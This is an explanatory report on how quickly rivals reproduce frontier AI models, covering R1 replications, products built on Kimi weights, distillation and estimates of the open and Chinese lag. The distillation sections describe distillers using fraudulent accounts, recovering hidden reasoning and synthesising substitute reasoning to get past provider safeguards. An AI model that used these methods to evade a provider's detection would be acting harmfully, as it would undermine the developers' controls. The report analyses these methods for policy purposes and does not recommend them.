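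The people who retrained LLaMA worked from Meta's paper, which listed the sources of the training text and the proportions of each. Nobody could have used the leaked weights to work out how to train it. In April 2023 a group led by the company Together used the paper's list to assemble a similar dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), called RedPajama. By June two Berkeley researchers had used RedPajama to train models from scratch, and these performed about as well as LLaMA's smaller versions.

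### Reproducing DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model to reason, but withheld the training data, the code and many of the settings. Within months, many groups had tried to fill in the missing parts. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares dozens of the resulting datasets and models.

The heart of the method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the better answers more likely, according to how far each one's score r lies above or below the group's average:

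advantage = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model gets 4 out of 16 right. The average score is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model learns more from a right answer when right answers are rarer, because the advantage is larger.

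In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report applying DeepSeek's published algorithm to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The resulting model scored 30 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details.

They found enough improvements to make up the difference. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Replacing such questions raised the score from 42 to 50, the largest single gain. They gained another six points by no longer penalising answers that the software had cut off for length, since the reasoning in them might have been sound. The final model beat DeepSeek's score in half as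 many training steps, and they published their results eight weeks after R1's release. They also released their code and 17,000 training questions, so the next group didn't have to rediscover these improvements.

*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, which aimed to reproduce all three stages of R1's training in public. Many projects took the shortcut of training smaller models on R1's worked answers.

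But hardly any of the teams that reproduced R1 built a model from scratch. Zhang and colleagues compare the reinforcement learning in 15 reproductions, 14 of which started from Alibaba's Qwen models or from versions of them that others had trained further. The exception was the electronics company Xiaomi, which used a small model of its own. All the models were far smaller than R1. DeepSeek's paper described a way to improve an existing model, and the method spread quickly because Alibaba had already given many people a good model to improve.

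### American products built on Chinese weights

Companies now sell products made in much the same way. In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes software for programmers, launched its coding model Composer 2 and described it as frontier-level. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from the open weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model made by Moonshot. Users worked this out after a developer spotted a Kimi identifier in Cursor's responses, and a Cursor co-founder then called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*. Moonshot said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement quoted by Willison.

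The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights. Cursor's engineers chose it after comparing several base models on their knowledge of code. They trained it further on a large collection of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated real sessions in Cursor's software. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, up from its predecessor's 47.9.

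A Cursor vice president said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. He had a reason to stress his company's share, and even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean three quarters of the model's ability came from Cursor, because the later training built on abilities the Kimi base already had. Cursor also used Kimi K2.5 for its next model, Composer 2.5, which ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. The weights let Cursor adapt the same base twice, but a better base would have had to come from Moonshot, another developer or a far more expensive project of Cursor's own.

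Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to law firms, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3 within weeks of K3's launch, according to Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in such stories, but American reporting describes the same trend. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese laboratory in almost every month of 2026. American companies that want a strong model to adapt have had few domestic options.

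Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, relied on Chinese models much less. It trained its open-weight model Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. According to Raschka's *Inkling architecture benchmark notes*, it then used examples written by Kimi K2.5 and other open models to start the next stage of training, but spent most of that stage's computing power on reinforcement learning. Without Kimi, Thinking Machines would still have had its own model but would have needed another source of examples, while Cursor and Harvey would have had to start from a different model.

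### Data and computing power

A few open-weight developers release their training data, which most keep private. Ai2 (2026), an American non-profit institute, publishes its training data along with its weights, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and code of a national model trained on public supercomputers. Anyone with enough chips could repeat these projects or change one element to see its effect. But neither group's models are among the most capable, so their releases are of limited help to developers trying to reach the frontier.

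Even with a complete published method, a builder still needs enough chips to train the model. Reflection had DeepSeek's published design, years of other open research and $2 billion from investors. It still needed 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for almost four weeks for Beam's basic training, then about 10,500 for another four weeks of reinforcement learning. The two stages took roughly 4 million and 7 million hours of chip time, respectively. Starting with a downloaded model that had only been through basic training would have saved Reflection little more than a third of the total. Beam is also well short of the frontier, where developers use considerably more chip time.

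## Can others build a similar system from one they can only query?

A rival that can only query a model can still train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. American officials now blame distillation for much of China's recent progress in AI. Distillation can't produce a frontier model by itself, because the rival also needs a good model to start from and enough chips to keep training it. People disagree about how much distillation helps a company that already has both.

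### How distillation works

Developers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The builder first writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming tasks. It sends these to the teacher, records the answers and throws out the bad ones, for instance code that fails its tests. Then it fine-tunes the student on the rest. At each point in a recorded answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to reduce

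loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and at 90% it is 0.1. Training to reduce this loss over millions of tokens makes the student write more like the teacher.

Researchers first used the term for a richer procedure, in which the student learns the probability that the teacher gave to every possible token. If the teacher put 55% on one word and 45% on another, the student could learn both figures from a single example. A customer with hosted access normally sees only the word that came out, and needs many examples to learn as much. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Ai2's open model Olmo 3, therefore describes today's practice as training on "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

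A teacher can also help without writing examples. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that builders use stronger models to clean their training data and grade the student's work. A simple program can check a sum, but checking a translation of a large piece of software into another programming language takes a capable model.

Reinforcement learning follows imitation, as it did in R1's training. The student has to learn from its own attempts at this stage, so the teacher's answers can't replace them. Lambert points out that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing cost of reinforcement learning, and the student's developer has to pay for it.

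### Where the savings come from

Distillation saves most when the teacher acquired its skill through expensive trial and error. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 tries. If it writes answers in groups of 16, as in the earlier example of DeepSeek's method, about 92% of the groups will contain no right answer, and the model will learn nothing from them. If imitating a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in five, only about 3% of the groups will be all wrong, and reinforcement learning can start to work. The student's developer gets those solutions for the price of the queries, without paying for the long search that the teacher's developer funded to find them.

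The potential saving has grown as developers rely more on trial and error to train models. American companies now use over half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

In 2023, distillation looked much less promising. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the imitations improved little on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its ability. The researchers concluded that open developers would do better to improve their base models.

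Two years later, DeepSeek got a very different result when it trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of those models, Qwen2.5-32B, then scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning alone brought the same starting model to only 47%, or 50% with improvements by ByteDance and Tsinghua. R1's solutions included long reasoning, so the smaller models could imitate a method as well as a style.

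Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the student models with their teacher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
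| Student based on Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student based on Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students learned from the same teacher, so most of the difference between them comes from their base models. The smallest did quite well on MATH, a set of easier problems, but on GPQA it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Gudibande and colleagues were right that the base model is important, even though imitation passed on more than style.

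The table doesn't show how the students performed before training. In a study published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times.

These experiments probably overstate what an outsider could gain from a closed model. DeepSeek was distilling a model it owned, so it could see the full reasoning and run unlimited queries. Mathematics also suits distillation unusually well. Epoch AI had only patchy evidence for broader abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of general ability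 several-fold, but not tenfold.

### What Chinese companies have collected

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about writing code and using software tools. Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on similar skills and on interpreting images. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, including requests for Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

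Lambert estimated in Interconnects that these exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for the comparable stage of training, so he thought the larger collections could meaningfully improve a model. He considered DeepSeek's share too small to matter and guessed that a small team there had been experimenting.

Anthropic reported much larger figures in September, saying that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. It attributed over 151 million of them, collected over three months, to Alibaba, according to 80,000 Hours. Better detection may explain part of the increase since February, and nobody outside Anthropic can check how it traced the accounts to particular companies.

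The American government made similar accusations that month. A joint advisory from the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the practice back to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government probably knew of it. They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure left out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

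Some evidence also comes from outside the American companies and their government. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. But much of this work has little to do with building frontier models. Developers often want a small model that keeps a few selected skills and costs less to run, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

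### How many months is distillation worth?

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. According to ChinaTalk, the institute began with computing power. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's R1 experiments, that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

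Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months works out at 3.25 months for each doubling:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(ratio of computing power)

On this scale, winning back 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings of computing power, or four times as much. 80,000 Hours gives the same figure, which is consistent with Epoch AI's "several-fold". To show how much the answer depends on the inputs, the table gives the remaining American lead for different values of distillation, first with the institute's ratio and then with the tenfold gap that Epoch AI uses for companies short of chips.

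| Distillation is worth | Months won back | Lead left if the ratio is 16 | Lead left if the ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 times the computing power | 3.3 | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 times | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The measured gap of six or seven months fits the institute's estimate, but it fits almost as well with a tenfold ratio and distillation worth a single doubling. We therefore can't tell from it whether distillation saves three months or six.

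The calculation also assumes that both sides would make equally good use of the same chips. If Chinese engineers are more efficient, some of the months credited to distillation are due to their efficiency instead. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, since companies with more chips can run more experiments. It lists other ways to gain from being behind, such as buying training datasets for much less than the leaders paid. It also thinks the real gap is about two months longer than the measured one, because American companies hold back their best models for longer. With a gap of nine months and a ratio of 16, Chinese companies would gain only four months in total from following.

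The most doubtful inference is from R1's student models to frontier models. DeepSeek showed that a large model could improve much smaller ones, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Alibaba and Moonshot are trying to improve large models that are already good, so a teacher model can add less.

A proper test would mean training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the Chinese companies keep private. Benchmark scores can't resolve the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, which we would expect if they had copied the programming skills, but also if Chinese companies had focused on the skills that customers pay for.

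### Could Chinese companies manage without it?

Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to what Chinese companies achieve in post-training, and doubts that anyone can easily express its effect in months. He explains in Interconnects that its benefits are very uneven. A company with no training data for some skill can improve quickly by copying the leader. But researchers have also found many cases where a teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse, so working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Kyle Chan likewise told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations of their own.

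A laboratory without a teacher model has other ways to get started. DeepSeek trained one version of R1, called R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. It reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read. Laboratories can also pay mathematicians, doctors and programmers to write out solutions, as American companies do on a large scale, and China has plenty of such people. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* describes distillation as mainly a quick way to fix a lack of data.

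These points show that Chinese companies could do without American models, but it might take them longer. Hiring experts costs more than sending queries, and R1-Zero's method was less efficient than starting from examples. The Institute for Progress was estimating this delay, and its figure is compatible with Lambert's view that Chinese engineers did most of the work.

CNAS argues from the companies' behaviour that the benefit of distillation must be large. Capable firms in a fiercely competitive market have put great effort into it, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't benefiting them. But queries are cheap compared with chips, so a company could sensibly buy millions of them for a modest improvement.

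### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument became public in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable 5. He described this as stealing American technology, and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called it a heist.

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several AI experts replied the next day that the officials had not justified the accusation. They added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, noted that K3 came out two weeks after Fable went public on 1 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

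Xian's joke is fair, since nobody could have trained all of K3 on Fable's answers in that time, but those answers could still have made a smaller contribution. Fable had been available before its withdrawal in June, and access returned on 1 July. Developers can also add a teacher's answers late in training. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its queries there within 24 hours. Moonshot could also have learned from older versions of Claude.

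The evidence that Moonshot used Claude is fairly strong. Anthropic said in February that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. According to Help Net Security, the September advisory added that Moonshot had been using American models since at least mid-2025 to improve its Kimi models at mathematics and software engineering. But none of this shows how much of K3's ability came from American models. Kratsios had been more measured in April, when he wrote in a White House memo that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

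"Theft" is also a misleading word for what the officials described. The legal research group LawAI notes that a distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or take its weights or source code. Distilling does usually break the developer's terms of service, which have long prohibited using a model's output to build a competitor. Lambert recalls that American academics used to worry about this rule, but that no company enforced it against smaller developers.

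Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Anthropic sells the product that its rivals are copying, and it campaigns for controls on chip exports, which many people thought had failed when DeepSeek did so well with so few chips. If DeepSeek's success came partly from Claude and ChatGPT, the controls look more effective, and Anthropic makes this argument itself. It has also asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies, and Moonshot wants credit for K3. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data from other people's models, so a crackdown could make his own work harder. CNAS nonetheless uses his estimate of the number of tokens to argue the opposite case.

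### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies had already hidden most of their models' reasoning from customers, because it is the most useful material for training a rival. In August 2026 they found that Chinese firms could still obtain it, and they moved to stop this. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now also run programs that flag suspicious requests. In OpenAI's own tests, the success rate of people trying to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic says the measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, at a possible cost of 5–7% of its revenue.

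Even a 90% cut would leave 18 million of the 180 million messages, more than Anthropic reported for all three companies in February. A 99% cut would leave fewer than two million. The estimate can't include distillers that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

The benefit of distillation probably falls more slowly than the amount of data. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the student's quality with a simple formula:

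quality = q_max − k / n^t

Here n is the number of tokens collected, q_max is the best the student could do with unlimited data, k measures how far it falls short with very little, and t is between 0 and 1. Each extra token helps less than the one before. If t is 0.5, losing 90% of the data makes the shortfall about three times as large, which lowers performance a lot if the student had little data to begin with and hardly at all if it had plenty.

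Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards. Hiding the reasoning works well for mathematics problems whose answer is a single number, but it protects software skills less well, because customers have to see the code and most of the steps the model takes, and a rival can run the code to check that it works. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to write plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on this substitute reasoning improved dramatically.

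Once a Chinese model has a skill, American safeguards can't stop that skill from spreading. CNAS points out that most leading Chinese companies release their weights, so others in China can distil from those models freely. To keep a new skill from spreading this way, an American company would have to stop everyone who tries to distil from its models, or at least everyone who would publish the resulting models.

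The September advisory suggested that companies could also give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This would spoil the distillers' data, but customers suspected by mistake would also be paying for bad answers. In Sen and colleagues' model of financial deterrents, a large enough penalty always stops distillation if the leading company can detect it reliably. The leader may then face no competition and can charge customers more. If detection is unreliable, the leader can make a cheap small version of its own model and undercut the copy. An American court would struggle to fine a company in Beijing, so the penalty would have to be something like the sanctions Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July.

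It is too early to say whether the defences have slowed Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware reported in November that DeepSeek was having trouble with hidden reasoning and that the gap between Chinese and American models might grow to nine months. But the United States was also making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, which could widen the gap too.

### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance, one of China's largest technology companies, has banned distilling from any other company's models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, gave the order to its AI division in July 2026. ByteDance had already banned distilling from closed models in 2023, according to AI Under Heaven, so the new rule extended the ban to open ones. The Chinese news outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult ever to get ahead. The Information's explanation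 was that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The company had reason to be careful because it owned TikTok, but the two motives are compatible.

Zhang admitted that the policy was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This is one of the few statements on the subject made against the speaker's interest, and it suggests that distillation gives ByteDance's rivals a real advantage. ByteDance can tolerate falling behind because it has other sources of income. A start-up that needs a competitive model within months to attract customers has much less choice about whether to use distillation. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories copied Claude "just to be fast".

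Zhang's claim that copying can't produce a lead is harder to assess. It is certainly true of pure imitation, and Sen and colleagues assume in their model that the student never equals the teacher. But real developers keep training their students after the imitation stage. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, which Lambert attributes in Interconnects largely to distillation from Opus. Lebovic argues that Zhipu's GLM 5.1 sometimes did better than American models at cybersecurity, whether or not Zhipu had distilled from them. A company that uses less computing power to catch up also has more left for its own ideas.

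But a company that has always copied may not have built what it needs to develop those ideas itself. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times they worry that using AI systems to help build their successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have.

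## How soon do comparable systems follow?

Open-weight models now match the best closed models after roughly three to six months, and Chinese models match American ones after about six or seven months. Outsiders waited nearly two years after GPT-3 for the weights of an equivalent model. These intervals are estimates that depend on who does the measuring. Kimi K3 is six weeks behind the frontier by one estimate and five months behind by another.

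### Looking back and looking forward

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag on the day its weights become public. The lag is the number of days since customers could first use a closed model with at least the same score on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier, a lag of 64 days. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows daily until the open-weight developer releases a better model.

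This figure measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Predicting how long only the first developer will have a new capability requires a forecast of when the follower will reach today's frontier. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. It estimates both for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

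Moonshot's K3 scored about 155.5, between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched for selected users on 7 April, scored about 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would need almost five more months to close the 5.5-point gap. More than three months had already passed since the Mythos launch, so the total lag would be about eight months. The trend line that scaling01 fitted to Moonshot's models gives 8.6 months, and the line for Chinese models as a whole gives 11.

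The two gaps would be equal if both sides improved at the same steady rate. The forward-looking gap is longer here because Anthropic had been gaining 25 points a year, much faster than Moonshot. But such forecasts depend on which index is used as well as the trend. On the index that Raschka uses, K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5, a model roughly on par with Mythos Preview, less than five months after Fable 5 came out.

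### The current figures

Raschka found that when their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla got an average of 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of six to seven months.

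Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

| Comparison | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open against closed | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
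| Open against closed | Epoch AI | Average, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open against closed | Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open against closed | Epoch AI | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese against American | Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Chinese against American | CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Chinese against American | scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |

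Epoch AI's open–closed and Chinese–American comparisons involve mostly the same models, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The two averages differ partly because they cover different periods and use different counting rules. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. The open–closed comparison treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the average would be six months, close to the Chinese–American figure.

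### Why the estimates disagree

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and estimates of how far it lags behind the leading models vary by test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it 3.4 months behind on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI judged it similar overall to a model six months older, but similar at hacking to one four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also gives a lag of four months on short hacking tasks, but nearly seven on simulated attacks with many steps.

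Kimi K3's standing varies even more between tests. It was only about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index's score, according to scaling01. K3 also beat every American model at designing web pages. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the target in a test of exploiting 41 software flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

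An index such as ECI avoids fixed weights by estimating how hard each test is. CAISI uses a simple version of the same idea:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − task's difficulty))

A program finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. By these estimates, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times DeepSeek V4's.

Developers also choose which results to publish, and can train their models for well-known tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models released two months earlier, while CAISI's evaluation found a gap of eight months. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that outside developers could not have trained for. V4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on three mathematics contests, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. This doesn't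 prove that DeepSeek tuned V4 to the public tests, because the unpublished ones also cover different skills. But Epoch AI reports that open models in general tend to do worse on unpublished tests.

The length of the lag also depends on which date is used for the leading model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, selected users got it on 7 April, and the public got the similar Fable 5 on 9 June. If Moonshot reaches these models' level on the ECI on 23 December, as scaling01 projected, its lag will be ten months measured from staff access, 8.6 months from selected users' access and 6.5 months from public release. Most published lags use public release dates, so ChinaTalk adds two months to them.

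A month also covers more progress than it used to. If the length of task that models can handle doubles at a steady rate, then

leader's task length / follower's task length = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla estimated that the length of the tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the models behind them can. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.1 times as long. A lag can shrink even if the follower gets no closer in ability. For example, a gap of eight ECI points takes nearly seven months to cover at OpenAI's recent pace but less than four at Anthropic's.

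### Is the gap widening?

Until the autumn of 2026, many signs pointed to a narrowing gap. AISI had found open models six to ten months behind on hacking through most of 2025, but four to seven months behind in its tests of the latest models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that China's performance gap with the US fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. Percentages are hard to convert into months, though, and they shrink automatically as the leaders approach a test's maximum score.

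The average lag for open models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) was three months up to October 2025 and had grown to four by early 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also interpreted CAISI's results in May as a widening gap between China and the United States.

Extrapolations also disagree. Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, so open models would catch up with closed ones in under a year if the trends for both continued. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

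Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between September and late November, adding some on which Chinese models do worse, so scores from the two dates are not directly comparable. In September, Mozilla found the best open model only three points behind. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported a score of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka's figures use a common scale, on which K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than K3.

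The often-repeated figure of nine months is a forecast, not a measurement. SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* traces it to an unnamed source, who told The Information about an estimate made inside DeepSeek. The estimate was that the gap would grow from between three and six months to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely.

Missed release dates are better evidence of a slowdown. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. It may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas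 computing power.

Longer intervals increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last:

average lag = lag at release + half the interval between releases

A developer whose models are 64 days behind at release is about five months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and about eight months behind if it releases one a year.

People close to the Chinese companies blame both the American safeguards against distillation and the shortage of chips. Kyle Chan, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the safeguards to have an effect sooner, because developers use other models' answers mainly in post-training, when they update an existing model. Limits on computing power matter more for the long pre-training runs behind flagship models. The American rule on renting chips abroad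 took effect only on 19 November, and some existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the rule can hardly explain earlier scores.

American companies may also have widened the gap by releasing models they already had. In July scaling01 argued that K3 seemed to have caught up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best systems, and predicted that this impression would disappear once the two companies released their next models.

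Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, give a reason to expect the gap to close again. They divide the history of language models into three eras, in which developers concentrated on size, then reasoning, then work as agents. In each era, a leading company moved ahead, and others worked out what it had done and caught up. Open models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it had taken in the previous one. Three eras are few to base a trend on, however. And by the time open models catch up to that first model, the leaders have usually released better ones.

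### Copying or shared inputs?

We would expect a short, steady lag if followers were copying the leader, but also if they were working independently with the same materials and fewer chips. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet text. Chinese laboratories also buy specialised training data, and many use chips from the same supplier, Nvidia. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power might reach each level of capability some months later without seeing the leader's model.

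To tell these explanations apart, we need to see whether the lag changes when access to the leader's models changes. Followers that depend on copying should fall further behind once the leader's models become harder to distil. If they depend instead on shared inputs, such as chips or data, the lag should stay about the same until their supply of those inputs changes.

The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of whether copying matters, because American companies tightened their safeguards two to three months before the chip rule took effect. GLM-5.5's delay is weak evidence that it does. One unnamed source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to the safeguards, but a model four times as large as its predecessor could easily be late for other reasons. The newspaper reports that the safeguards slowed Moonshot too, yet K3.1 Pro came out after they were in place and had a shorter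 lag than K3. Moonshot may have collected the data for it before the safeguards were tightened.

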